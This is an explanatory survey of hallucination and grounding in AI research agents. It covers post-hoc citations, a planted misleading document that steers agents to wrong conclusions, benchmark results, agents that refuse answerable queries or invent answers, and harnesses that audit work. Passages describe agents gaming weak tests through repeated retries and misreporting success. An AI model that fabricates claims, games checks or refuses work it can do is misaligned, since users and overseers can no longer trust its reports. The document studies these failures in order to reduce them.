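An agent that searches the web may also find sources that disagree. *DRNOISE* (2026) added one plausible document with a wrong answer to the material available to research agents. This could lead an agent to a confident, well-cited but wrong conclusion, even though accurate records were still available. An agent can also find such a document without anyone having planted it, and *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) treats credible but false pages as an ordinary hazard of research on the open web.

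### Citations that come after the answer

A citation usually suggests that the writer got the claim from the source. But a model can produce an answer from memory and then look for a passage to cite, which *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* calls post-rationalisation. Suppose a model has learned in training that Berlin is the capital of Germany. It might cite a document that says so, and the citation would be correct even though the model didn't get the answer from that document. Or it might cite a document about Berlin's nightlife because the word "Berlin" appears there. The paper calls a citation faithful only if the document supports the statement and also helped cause the model to make it.

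Some systems write the answer first and then find all their citations in a separate search. These citations can help a reader check a claim but can't show where it came from. Systems that write the answer and citations together might do better, so researchers tested one, the 104-billion-parameter model Command R+. They took a short phrase from an answer, added it to a different passage and asked the question again. The model cited the altered passage in 57% of cases when it was a relevant passage that the first answer had not cited, 55% when the first answer had cited it for something else, and 12% when it was a random passage.

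In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the test with smaller models and added a control in which they planted nothing. In one case, Qwen2.5-7B correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in a Batman film and cited the article about him. They then added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, although the article was still in its context.

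In the control, which added no phrase, a passage that the model had already cited for another sentence stayed cited somewhere in the answer every time. A high citation rate for such passages therefore shows very little unless researchers check which sentence the citation belongs to, and this may have inflated the earlier 55%. In the control, the model never cited relevant passages that it had not already cited, so the added words accounted for the whole effect on those passages. The citation moved for 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of claims on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 2.9% on a set based on web pages.

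Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other developers had trained from the same Qwen model by rewarding correct answers. None cited more faithfully than the original model, and one was 3 percentage points worse on the web questions. This makes sense if the reward doesn't depend on citations. The test could have missed an improvement of less than about 7 points, and it gave the agents five fixed passages instead of letting them search.

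The model may have answered from the Ledger article and then chosen the citation by matching words, so a citation that moves doesn't prove that the answer came from memory. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that citing the plot summary could also count as following the instruction to answer from the passages, since the planted words were in it. The result is better evidence about how models choose citations than about where they get answers. It fits *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026), which examined a model's internal processing and found that its decisions to cite relied heavily on shallow cues such as matching names.

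Changing the relevant fact in the source tests more directly where an answer came from. If a tester changes the contract price from $14.20 to $15.10 and the agent still reports $14.20, it probably didn't get the figure from the contract.

Readers also need to know where in a document to look. *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (2026) found that models reliably identified the right document but were much worse at locating the exact text that supported a claim. If an answer correctly cites an 80-page contract but not the passage, the reader still has to search the contract for it.

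### Why finding the rule is not enough

Many tasks require an agent to follow a procedure instead of looking up a single fact. Soni and colleagues tested agents on two such tasks from professional work. In the first, the agent had to read a hospital discharge summary and list the correct diagnosis codes from ICD-10-CM, the American system for classifying diagnoses. The index and code list alone run to more than 3,200 pages, and the 1,000 cases averaged 12.85 codes each. In the second, which covered 200 criminal cases, the agent had to calculate the offense level, a number that helps determine a sentence under American federal guidelines.

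All the agents used GPT-5 and had access to the same manuals. The simplest version searched once and answered. The second, agentic RAG, could search over several rounds. The third used ReAct, in which the model alternates between reasoning and calling tools. Its tools let it browse particular parts of the manuals. The full harness used the same browsing tools but divided the work among specialised agents, including one that checked the final result.

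| Method | All codes right | Correct codes found | Main diagnosis right | Offense level right | Average error in offense level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single search | 1% | 33% | 42.7% | 7.5% | 2.87 |
| Agentic RAG | 1% | 37% | 45.7% | 11% | 2.80 |
| ReAct | 1% | 26.8% | 20% | 15.5% | 3.04 |
| Full harness | 0.7% | 27.4% | 50.1% | 14.5% | 2.34 |

More elaborate methods helped with sentencing but hardly changed the share of patients whose codes were all correct. That measure is very strict, since an agent that got each of 13 codes right 90% of the time, independently, would complete the whole list in only about 25% of cases. But the agents found far fewer than 90% of the codes, so strict scoring isn't the main explanation. The prompts for both RAG versions may have contributed, because they told the model to leave out codes whose support was unclear. The sentencing result somewhat understates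 the harness's performance, since a provider's content filter stopped 35 of its 200 cases. Excluding those cases, its success rate would be about 17.6%.

The researchers then looked for the first visible mistake in 50 failed ReAct runs. In 38, the agent strayed from the overall procedure, often by choosing the wrong starting point and then reasoning coherently from it. It stopped too soon in 7 and missed a required element in 5. An example of a wrong starting point could involve a patient with metastatic cancer, high blood pressure and a drug reaction who comes in for chemotherapy. The guidelines require the code for the chemotherapy visit to come first. An agent that starts from the cancer can find a genuine rule for every later step and still produce the wrong list of codes.

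Soni and colleagues did not try to separate retrieval failures from reasoning failures, but another benchmark gives a rough idea of the split. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) had agents handle customer requests for a simulated financial company, using rules spread across about 700 linked documents. According to *Learning on the Job* (2026), leading models completed about 25% of these tasks on a single attempt when they had to search for the documents. With the necessary documents already in the prompt, the best models completed about 40%. Supplying the right documents therefore removed only about a fifth of the failures.

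A rule rarely settles a case by itself. The agent has to establish that the rule applies, check for exceptions elsewhere in the manual, and reconsider earlier decisions when it finds one. Similarity search may miss these exceptions, because an exception can share few words with the case it affects. Each code on a patient's list might have an accurate citation, but the list could still be incomplete or wrong because of rules the agent never looked up.

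## How far does searching reduce hallucination in practice?

Models with search hallucinate little on topics that the web covers well. On FActScore, which tests the accuracy of facts in long answers, GPT-5 with thinking has a hallucination rate of 3.7% without search (OpenAI, *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*) and 1.0% with it (OpenAI, *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*).

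Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) argue in *HalluHard* that tests like these have become too easy. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, GPT-5 with search gets 95.1% right, and about 3% of the test's reference answers are probably wrong. They therefore built a benchmark that stays difficult when a model can search. Claude Opus 4.5's average hallucination rate on this benchmark was 60.0% without search and 30.2% with it.

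### Four difficult subjects

The benchmark has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on legal cases, published research and medical guidelines, and 200 on coding. Half of the research questions come from papers with 5 to 30 citations, and half from papers with more than 1,000. After each of the model's first two answers, another language model plays the user and asks a follow-up question, so each conversation has three turns. Every question includes an instruction to cite sources for factual claims.

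A grading system then splits each answer into single claims and reads the full text of the cited sources, including PDFs. It checks separately whether each source exists as the model described it and whether it supports the claim. A claim that fails either check counts as hallucinated. In one example, a model wrote that SimpleQA covers "time-sensitive knowledge" and cited the right paper, but the paper says that the answers should not change over time.

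Answers about code rarely cite anything, so the grader checks for packages, imports and functions that do not exist and marks the whole answer as hallucinated if it finds one. To limit costs, Fan and colleagues used 100 opening questions in each of the other subjects and graded up to five claims per answer.

| Subject | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2 thinking | GPT-5.2 thinking with search |
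|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Coding | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

Search helped most with research and medical questions. The hallucination rate rose slightly in two of the eight comparisons, for GPT-5.2 on legal cases and for Claude on coding. Either increase could be due to chance in samples of this size, so search seems to have made little difference there.

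The rates without search are high partly because the instructions require the model to cite papers it can't look up, so it must recall titles, authors and details from memory. A true statement with a misremembered citation counts as a hallucination. The fall from 60% to 30% therefore measures how much search improves cited claims, and probably overstates the improvement in how many of those claims are true. The average also mixes two units, since the coding figure is a share of responses and the others are shares of claims.

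### Real papers, unsupported claims

For the research questions, Fan and colleagues also reported results for the two checks separately. Search cut Claude's reference errors from 38.6% to 7.0% and its content errors from 83.9% to 29.5%. A claim can fail both checks, so subtracting the reference error rate from the overall rate gives the share of claims that cite a real source that does not support them.

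| Model | Reference errors | Content errors | Real source, unsupported claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% | 45.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 29.5% | 22.6% |
| GPT-5.2 thinking | 28.1% | 73.8% | 47.2% |
| GPT-5.2 thinking with search | 6.4% | 51.6% | 46.2% |

With search, GPT-5.2 cited far fewer papers that did not exist, but nearly half of its claims still had a real citation that failed to support them, about the same share as without search (last column). These errors take longer to find than invented papers, because a reader can check in a minute whether a paper exists but has to read it to see whether it supports the claim.

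One cause is that many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from their search results. The grader could open them, so it compared the models' claims with text that the models may never have seen. Fan and colleagues think the gap between Claude and GPT-5.2 is likely explained by their choice of sources, since Claude cited encyclopedic pages much more often and GPT-5.2 more often cited research papers. If so, some of Claude's advantage comes from citing pages that are easier to read, which would not help someone who needs the original research.

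*Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* found a similar gap between document and passage. For the purchasing agent, this would mean finding the right contract, citing it, and still giving a price it had not read there.

The grader makes mistakes as well. Two postgraduate students labelled more than 120 claims from ten research answers, and the grader agreed with their joint verdict on 97.0% of reference checks and 87.9% of content checks. The students agreed with each other on 92.5% of the content checks. Errors of that size are too small to explain Claude's fall from 83.9% to 29.5%, but they make the 29.5% somewhat uncertain. The students did not check legal or medical answers.

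### Obscure facts, extra thinking and later turns

Fan and colleagues ran a smaller experiment to see when models guess. They wrote 350 short questions, some about artworks and research papers they had invented and others about real but obscure ones. Models tended to decline questions about the invented works and guess about the obscure ones. The training data may contain enough about a little-known painting for the model to attempt an answer, but not enough for it to get the answer right. This fits the familiar-name circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where recognizing a name can suppress the model's default refusal.

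Reasoning reduced hallucination in some models. GPT-5.2's hallucination rate on legal cases fell from 46.4% with no reasoning to 28.8% with a little, rose to 33.5% at the medium setting, and fell to 25.7% at the highest. Claude Opus 4.5's rate stayed between 44.7% and 46.2% at every setting. Models that reasoned more also wrote longer answers with more references, which gave them more details to get wrong.

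In the experiment with short questions, GPT-5.2 declined to answer more often with thinking than without it, especially on obscure facts, while DeepSeek's models declined less often with thinking. Kirichenko and colleagues had found that reasoning training made models worse at abstaining, so the effect seems to depend on the model.

Hallucination rates rose from turn to turn in the subjects that required citations. Between 3% and 20% of the wrong references in a first answer reappeared later in the conversation, which resembles the self-conditioning that Sinha and colleagues measured. The rate fell in coding, where conversations often began with a broad request to build something and narrowed to fixing one function, which left less to invent. These results come from three-turn conversations with models from 2025, so we can't tell from them how the rate would change by an agent's hundredth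 search.

### Can an agent search for every claim?

If search halves the error rate, an agent could in principle look up everything it asserts. The usual objection is cost, and Fan and colleagues' grader gives a rough estimate because it does much the same work. It searches up to five times for each claim, opens the most promising pages and decides whether they settle the matter. The searches for about 120 claims cost $0.11, less than a tenth of a cent per claim, excluding the cost of the language model that read the results. The two students needed around ten hours for a similar number of claims.

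A long research task contains several hundred claims and decisions. The search fees for 500 of them would total about 46 cents. Fees are therefore a weak reason not to search when preparing a legal brief or making a large purchase, though they could matter to a company that answers millions of routine questions. Time and context are harder to save. Running five searches for each of 500 claims would take 2,500 searches, and the pages returned would soon fill the model's context. The context would then have to be summarised, which risks losing evidence.

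Fan and colleagues recommend that models become better at recognising their own uncertainty and search when a question involves obscure facts. This would avoid most searches, but their experiment shows that it is difficult because models tend to guess on obscure facts. An agent could instead decide whether to search based on how much an error would matter. The purchasing agent should look up the cartridge price however confident it is, because the total depends on it.

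### Auditing a research run from plan to report

More searching also gives an agent more material to misuse. Deep research agents, such as those from OpenAI and Google, search the web over many rounds and write a long report. In *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026) checked the whole run instead of only the report. They describe the run as a loop in which the agent plans actions such as search queries, a search engine returns documents, and the agent summarises what it found as claims before planning again. The report is the last summary.

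The evaluator splits the user's request into separate restrictions, the plans into single actions and the summaries into single claims. It then measures four types of hallucination.

Grounding hallucinations are claims that the sources do not support. The evaluator first compares each claim in the report with the documents it cites. If they don't support it, the evaluator looks through everything else the agent retrieved. A claim with support there is a misattribution, and one with no support anywhere is a fabrication. For claims made during the research, the evaluator uses all the retrieved documents from the start, and it also accepts a claim that follows from earlier supported ones. With C for the number of claims, the rate is

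H_G = (C_fabricated + C_misattributed) / C_total

Intent hallucinations are failures to do what the user asked. Some actions misread the request. In other cases the agent silently drops a restriction, such as "full-time" in a search for jobs. With A for actions and Q for restrictions,

H_I = A_deviating / A_total + Q_neglected / Q_total

Propagation hallucinations are actions that look sensible but rest on an earlier hallucinated claim:

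H_P = A_propagated / A_total

Noise-induced hallucination means that the agent retrieved relevant evidence and did not use it. The evaluator groups similar passages into clusters and ranks the clusters by relevance to the request. For each ignored cluster c, the penalty is

P_c = S × N / R

where S is the number of passages in the cluster, R is its rank (1 is the most relevant) and N is the number of lower-ranked clusters that the agent did use. Suppose the purchasing agent retrieves six passages about the current contract price. They rank first, but it ignores them and uses two less relevant clusters. The penalty is 6 × 2 / 1 = 12. If the same cluster ranked fourth and two lower-ranked ones were used, the penalty would be 3. The final score, H_N, is the sum of the penalties divided by the worst possible sum, so it lies between 0 and 1.

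### What six research agents got wrong

Zhan and colleagues ran five commercial agents and an open-source one from Salesforce on DeepHalluBench, their set of 100 queries. Half call for a report and half for a short answer.

| Agent | Fabricated claims | Misattributed claims | Neglected restrictions | Propagated actions | Unused evidence (H_N) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 11.0% | 11.0% | 18.8% | 1.1% | 0.28 |
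| OpenAI | 14.6% | 7.5% | 4.2% | 0.6% | 0.31 |
| Perplexity | 9.8% | 12.2% | 18.4% | 0.2% | 0.39 |
| Qwen | 11.5% | 11.4% | 10.5% | 1.8% | 0.24 |
| Grok | 15.1% | 12.6% | not visible | not visible | 0.48 |
| Salesforce | 10.6% | 21.4% | 28.5% | 0.9% | 0.10 |

Fabricated and misattributed claims together make up 22% to 23% of claims from four of the six agents. Those four differ mainly in the split between the two. OpenAI's agent had the fewest misattributions but the second most fabrications. That is not an obvious improvement, because an editor can fix the citation for a misattributed claim using something else the agent read, while a fabricated claim has no such source.

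Salesforce's agent had the lowest score for unused evidence, probably because it retrieved a narrower range of material and so had less to overlook, but it neglected more of the users' restrictions than any other agent. Actions based on a misreading of the request were rare, at under 4% for every agent whose plans were visible.

These rates are probably higher than they would be for ordinary requests, because Zhan and colleagues took 75 of the queries from three existing benchmarks, choosing the ones on which two other research agents hallucinated most. The commercial agents don't publish structured logs, so the researchers rebuilt each run from what the agent's web interface displayed. Grok's interface shows no plans. If an agent read a page that its interface didn't list, a claim based on that page would count as a fabrication.

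The evaluator's errors also limit comparisons between agents. Its claim checker was right 95.2% of the time on FEVER, a standard fact-checking test, but 87.3% of the time on a test of scientific claims. A one-point difference in fabrication, such as the one between Perplexity and Salesforce, therefore means very little. Two annotators labelled about 8,800 claims, actions and restrictions from 20 other runs, agreeing with a kappa of 0.83 before they settled their disagreements. The researchers used these labels to improve the evaluator over three rounds.

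### Do the errors start early?

Zhan and colleagues describe a domino effect, although fewer than 2% of actions rested on an earlier hallucination. That figure covers only planned actions, such as a search for more details about an event that never happened. The domino effect also includes claims that follow from earlier false claims. Those later claims may never influence a search.

The researchers traced these chains by linking two errors if the later one followed from or relied on the earlier one, and divided each run into three equal stages. For Gemini and OpenAI, more than 57% of the errors that led to others came in the first stage. Zhan and colleagues conclude that agents need to correct errors early. Salesforce's agent had fewer errors of this kind in the first stage, and over 40% of its errors came in the last.

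The 57% for Gemini and OpenAI could arise even if early errors were no more likely than late ones to cause an error at any given later step, because an early error has more of the run left in which to cause others. If errors occurred evenly throughout a run and each was equally likely to lead to any later one, the first third would contain 5/9 of the starting points, or about 56%. It's still sensible to correct errors early, because this avoids having to redo the work that depends on them.

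The links between earlier and later errors are also inferred. If a report repeats a false statement from an early summary, the agent may have copied it, or the same misleading page may have caused the mistake both times.

On the 50 queries with short answers, most agents that failed had first fabricated something in an intermediate summary. When a run failed without any earlier hallucination, Salesforce's agent usually declined to answer, while the commercial agents often made up an answer at the end.

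### Answering the impossible and refusing the possible

Of the 50 short-answer queries, 25 have an answer. For the other 25, Zhan and colleagues changed a detail, such as a date, so that nothing could meet all the restrictions, and checked by hand that no answer remained. The correct response to these queries is that there is no answer. The team ran each query twice and counted it as correct if either response was correct.

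The second column of figures below is calculated from each agent's overall refusal rate, assuming that every refusal of an impossible query counted as correct. These figures do not appear in the paper.

| Agent | Answerable queries: correct | Answerable queries: refused | Impossible queries: refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 12% | 28% | 0% |
| Grok | 24% | 12% | 8% |
| OpenAI | 28% | 16% | 28% |
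| Perplexity | 16% | 52% | 32% |
| Qwen | 0% | 48% | 72% |
| Salesforce | 0% | 80% | 80% |

Zhan and colleagues sort the agents into three pairs. They call Gemini and Grok over-confident because they almost never recognised an impossible query. They call Qwen and Salesforce over-conservative because they rejected most of the impossible queries but solved none of the others. OpenAI and Perplexity fall between these pairs, with some success on both kinds of query.

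Salesforce's agent refused answerable and impossible queries equally often, so its 80% on impossible queries shows no ability to recognise them. Perplexity and Gemini refused answerable queries more often than impossible ones, and Gemini refused only answerable ones. Only Qwen was clearly more likely to refuse impossible queries than answerable ones, and its answers to the answerable queries were wrong. For OpenAI, the difference between the two kinds amounts to three queries, and two runs of the same agent could differ on as many as three.

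A single accuracy score would not show any of this. Salesforce had the best overall score, 40%, but a program that rejected every query without searching would get 50%.

An agent may find nothing because there is no answer or because it did not search well enough. With queries this hard, a failed search is little evidence for either explanation. To reject an impossible query on good grounds, the agent would have to find evidence that the restrictions conflict, for example that the only person who fits the others was born in the wrong year. Otherwise, the honest response is to say that it did not find an answer. The test gives that response the same credit as a proof that no answer exists, so an agent that gives up easily can score well on the impossible half of the queries.

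### Evidence that comes late or only once

Zhan and colleagues also examined which retrieved passages supported the agents' claims. The number of passages used fell steeply late in a run. Scores for unused evidence tended to rise at the same time, even when the retrieved documents had become more relevant. The researchers call this an anchor effect and suggest that early findings fill the context and make agents less responsive to better information.

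That would be a serious fault in a long task, and it would fit the confirmation-seeking searches described in *LiveBrowseComp*. But the same pattern would appear if an agent had already found its answer and ran a few more searches to confirm it. Those later searches might return excellent documents that the agent doesn't need.

Agents also seemed to prefer evidence that many sources repeated. Among the most relevant quarter of clusters in each run, they ignored 83.6% of the small clusters and 74.4% of the large ones. All six agents ignored small clusters more often, by between 6 and 12 percentage points. Zhan and colleagues call this preference homogeneity bias.

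Part of that gap may arise because the researchers counted a cluster as used if the agent used any of its passages, which gives large clusters more chances to qualify. If an agent used each passage with a probability of 5%, regardless of content, it would ignore about 90% of clusters with two passages and 60% of those with ten. The large clusters were also slightly more relevant on average, though the researchers compared clusters of similar relevance to limit the effect of this difference.

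Both patterns would matter most when one document corrects others. Suppose the purchasing agent finds the old cartridge price in ten catalogues and emails early on, and finds the new price in one contract amendment during its last search. The amendment overrides the other documents, but an agent that followed both patterns would report the old price and could cite ten real documents for it.

To separate habit from good judgement, researchers could give an agent the same documents in a different order, or add copies of one passage, and see whether its answer changed. Since the evidence would be the same, a change would show that order or repetition had influenced the agent.

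## Can an agent's work be checked before it is delivered?

An agent can check its work in several ways before delivering it. These differ mainly in how independent their evidence is of the model that wrote the answer. If the model recalled a wrong price for the filter cartridges, it will probably rely on the same wrong memory when it rereads its report. Opening the contract gives it evidence that doesn't come from its memory.

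| Check | What a pass can establish | A false solution that can still pass |
|---|---|---|
| The model rereads its own answer | The answer seems right to the model that wrote it | A price that the model misremembers both times |
| A second model reads the answer | Another reader sees no obvious fault | A plausible price that neither model looks up |
| Comparison with sources | The source supports the claim | A price from an outdated contract |
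| Running code or tests | This version gave the expected results in these cases | A program that fails in cases nobody tested |
| A formal proof checker | The conclusion follows from the stated definitions and assumptions | A valid proof of the wrong statement |

### Rereading without new evidence

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested the weakest of these checks in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. A model answered a question, reviewed its answer and answered again, with no outside feedback. The researchers compared this with a method from earlier studies that stopped as soon as the model's answer matched the correct one.

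| Model and test | First answer | After one review | After two reviews | Stopping at the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% | 85.5% |

The last column shows why earlier studies had found that self-correction worked. A model that stops once its answer is right can never spoil a correct answer, so even random changes would raise its score on multiple-choice questions. Without that stopping rule, GPT-3.5 kept its answer on about three quarters of the mathematics problems. When it changed an answer, it replaced a right one with a wrong one more often than the reverse.

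The wording of the review prompt also mattered. Llama-2's mathematics score fell from 62.0% to 43.5% when it was asked to report any serious problems, but only to 58.0% when it was asked to verify the answer. Asking a model to find problems may lead it to report some even when there are none.

These models are now old, and later work is more favourable to self-correction. Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, inserted errors into models' reasoning and let the models continue. A range of open-weight models, including some not trained in long reasoning, corrected the errors within the same response. The researchers suggest that reasoning training amplifies an ability that models already have.

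The two results are compatible because an inserted error conflicts with what the model would have written, while its own errors come from the same tendencies that guide its review.

### A second reader

Several copies of a model can criticise one another's answers. Huang and colleagues tested this with three copies of GPT-3.5, which scored 83.0% in school mathematics after two rounds of debate, using nine responses in total. A majority vote among nine separate answers scored 88.2%, so voting was more accurate with the same number of responses. Voting works when the copies make different mistakes, but it would not help if most of them recalled the same wrong price.

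The harness in *OneDayAgent* (Zheng, Fang and colleagues, 2026) splits an everyday request, such as editing a slide deck, into up to six subtasks and combines the results. The same underlying model then checks the finished files against the original request. If the check fails, the agent gets up to three attempts at repair. In one run, the subtask that should have edited a presentation failed with a file error. The final check showed that the presentation was missing, and the repair step produced it.

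The researchers tested the harness on 104 tasks with the model GLM-5.2, with and without each component. Scores run from 0 to 1.

| | No final check | Final check |
|---|---|---|
| Request not split | 0.771 (27.6 minutes per task) | 0.804 (29.7 minutes) |
| Request split into subtasks | 0.804 (38.1 minutes) | 0.821 (53.6 minutes) |

The check seems to improve results using few extra resources, but it can't have caused all of the gain in the first row. With the check, seven fewer tasks scored zero, yet the harness sent only about four tasks for repair. The check doesn't alter files that it passes, so at least three of the seven must have improved for another reason, probably ordinary variation between runs.

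The check also accepted many imperfect results. In the full version, 95 tasks passed at the first attempt and another 6 after repair, but only 58 earned a perfect score, so at least 43 of the accepted results were imperfect. Five tasks scored zero, but the check ultimately rejected only three, so it accepted at least two results that earned no points.

Its instructions help to explain this. The model must check whether the files contain the requested deliverables, have real substance and address the key requirements, but it must not reject a task because it can see only a file's name and size. This check would catch a missing spreadsheet, but it would probably pass a complete and tidy one built on an invented price.

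### Checking a report claim by claim

To catch the invented price, a checker has to compare the report with its sources.

1. **Split.** The checker divides the report into single claims and gives each one its context. "It costs $14.20" becomes a claim about one product, one supplier and one date.
2. **Find the evidence.** It opens the cited passage, then looks through the agent's other sources and runs a new search if necessary.
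3. **Test the support.** It applies the attribution test from Rashkin and colleagues. For a figure, it compares the value, unit, item and date. For a calculation, it repeats the arithmetic from inputs it has already confirmed.
4. **Revise or withdraw.** It corrects claims that the evidence contradicts and replaces wrong citations. It removes claims with no support or labels them as unconfirmed. Then it rechecks everything that depended on a changed claim.

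The graders that Fan et al. and Zhan et al. built use the first three steps to score a finished report. An agent that checks its own draft also needs the fourth step.

In an invented example, the purchasing agent has opened the contract but copied the price incorrectly. It writes: "Under section 4 of the contract, cartridges cost $12.40 each, so 400 a month will cost $59,520 a year. A rival supplier has quoted $13.50, or $64,800 a year, so the firm should stay with its current supplier." Section 4 does set the price of these cartridges, but at $14.20 each.

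| Claim | Evidence | Action |
|---|---|---|
| The firm orders 400 cartridges a month | The order database shows 400 | Keep |
| The contract price is $12.40 | Section 4 gives $14.20 | Correct to $14.20 |
| The yearly cost is $59,520 | 400 × 12 × $14.20 = $68,160 | Correct to $68,160 |
| The rival would cost $64,800 a year | The quotation gives $13.50, and 400 × 12 × $13.50 = $64,800 | Keep |
| The firm should stay with its current supplier | The rival is $3,360 a year cheaper | Withdraw |

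A checker would pass this report if it only confirmed that section 4 exists, only looked for matching words, or only repeated the calculation from the report's own figures. The checker also needs a record of which claims depend on which others, because the recommendation in the last row cites no source, yet correcting the price reverses it.

Claim checking can't easily detect what a report leaves out. Suppose section 9 of the contract gives a 10% discount on orders above 300 a month, and the report doesn't mention it. Every corrected claim about section 4 would still match its source, but the firm would pay $12.78 per cartridge, and the current supplier would be cheaper after all.

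### Letting only audited results carry forward

A check at the end may come too late if dozens of steps already depend on a mistake. *LongHorizon-Harness* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) therefore checks the work after every subtask. It divides the job among three roles, normally all filled by the same model.

- The manager keeps a record of the task's state and writes a contract for the next subtask, with conditions for accepting the result. It has no access to the computer on which the work takes place.
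- The executor carries out the subtask in a fresh context and reports what it did. The harness then discards its working history.
- The auditor inspects the resulting files, screens or programs with read-only tools. It sees the executor's report but not its reasoning or its record of actions. If the harness detects that the auditor changed anything relevant, the audit can't count as evidence of completion.

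If T is the task, Sᵢ the recorded state at round i and Vᵢ all the audit reports so far, the manager's next move is

(Sᵢ₊₁, qᵢ₊₁, cᵢ₊₁) = Φ(T, Sᵢ, Vᵢ)

Here c is the next contract and q is a decision to continue, finish, ask the user or report that the task is blocked. The formula doesn't include the executor's report, so the executor can't record a success just by claiming it. The manager marks each requirement, file or fact as completed, pending, blocked or untrusted, and cites the audit evidence. In the supplier task, a price recalled from memory should stay pending until an auditor has seen it in the supplier's contract.

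In one run, an agent had to save screenshots of two views of a data pipeline, but it saved a screenshot of the first view under the filename meant for the second. The auditor compared the screenshot with the requirement and rejected it, and the next executor captured the right view. *OneDayAgent*'s final check could miss this kind of mistake if it used only the image's name and size.

Ma and colleagues compared their harness with simpler ones on three benchmarks of long computer tasks.

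| Benchmark | Model | Completed without audits | Completed with audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| WeaveBench, 114 tasks | Qwen 3.7-Plus | 51.8% | 80.7% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Qwen 3.7-Plus | 69.7% | 77.2% |
| OSWorld 2.0, 108 tasks | Qwen 3.7-Plus | 2.8% | 8.3% |
| OSWorld 2.0, 34 of the tasks | Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.6% | 35.3% |

The paper's abstract gives 20.0% and 34.3% for the last row, but its scores for individual tasks support the figures here. The first two rows are the fairest comparisons, because both systems used the same model and the same coding agent, Claude Code. On OSWorld, both agents could operate the screen, but only the audited agent could run commands.

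The gains are large, but the study has no ablation that removes only the auditor, so we can't tell how much came from auditing and how much from better planning, fresh contexts or extra computation. Zheng and colleagues did isolate the effect of their check, but that check was much weaker.

Some results also got worse with auditing. Claude completed seven of the 34 OSWorld tasks without audits. With audits, it completed eight new tasks but failed three of the original seven, scoring zero on two of them. On Terminal-Bench, Qwen's success rate rose from 59.3% to 88.9% in system administration but fell from 91.7% to 75.0% in mathematics and from 79.2% to 66.7% in data science. The mathematics figures cover only 12 runs, so that drop could be due to chance.

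Ma and colleagues offer another explanation for some of the losses. The auditor doesn't rely on the executor's account of its work, but it does rely on the manager's understanding of the task, and certain tasks have pass marks or conventions that the auditor can't see. If the manager misreads such a task, the executor follows the wrong contract and the auditor confirms that it did, which leads to what Ma and colleagues call "a confidently verified wrong answer".

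### When the test is wrong

Running a program produces evidence that doesn't depend on any model's assessment of it, but that evidence covers only the version and cases tested. A harness can prevent mistakes like GPT-5.6 Sol's in *AgentSWE* by testing the exact file it is about to deliver.

Tests can also be wrong in two ways. A flawed test may reject correct work, as Kaynar and colleagues' first monitor did. Suppose the purchasing manager asks for a program that calculates yearly costs, and the test looks for a function called "annual_total", a name that wasn't in the request. A correct program whose function has a different name fails. The agent may then report failure on a task it has solved, or damage a working program while trying to pass the test.

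The opposite fault, a test that passes wrong work, does more harm to grounding. The agent can truthfully report that all tests passed, and a user who sees this confirmed in the log has less reason to look further, even though the results don't show that the program works.

Retries make a wrong program more likely to pass a test. Suppose a test passes 20% of wrong programs, and an agent that can't solve the task submits five different wrong ones. If their chances of passing are independent, the probability that at least one passes is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. If the agent keeps trying until the test passes, it is therefore likely to deliver a hallucinated solution with a passing test result.

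Tests the agent writes itself are weaker still, because they can contain the same misunderstanding as its program. If the agent thinks a contract year has ten months, both the program and the test will multiply by ten. Tests the agent can't see avoid this problem and make it harder to tailor a program to the test. But the agent can't use them to confirm that it has met the real standard, which is the difficulty Ma and colleagues describe.

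### Proofs that a computer can check

In mathematics, a check can cover every case at once. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs. Its small, trusted checking program accepts a step only if it follows from the rules of logic, the definitions and earlier results. An author can leave a gap with the placeholder "sorry", but the gap is easy to find.

In August 2026, OpenAI published solutions to ten problems that had each been open for at least ten years. Quartz (2026) reported that the ten formal proofs, written in Lean, contained no "sorry", the placeholder for a missing step. OpenAI states in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that an AI system generated the mathematical arguments and that company staff helped prepare the manuscripts and formalise the proofs.

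A false solution can still pass if the formal statement differs from the intended one. For example, Lean will accept a proof that every even prime number greater than two is a perfect square, because there are no even primes greater than two. Someone who understands the problem therefore has to read the definitions and the theorem statement, but the computer can check the proof.

OpenAI's next release, on October 6, 2026, was much larger and only partly formalised. It contained 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the model was given about 4,000 problems, and most results took about three hours of computation at the level of ChatGPT Pro. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*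 adds, citing *Scientific American*, that nearly all came from a single agent responding to a single prompt.

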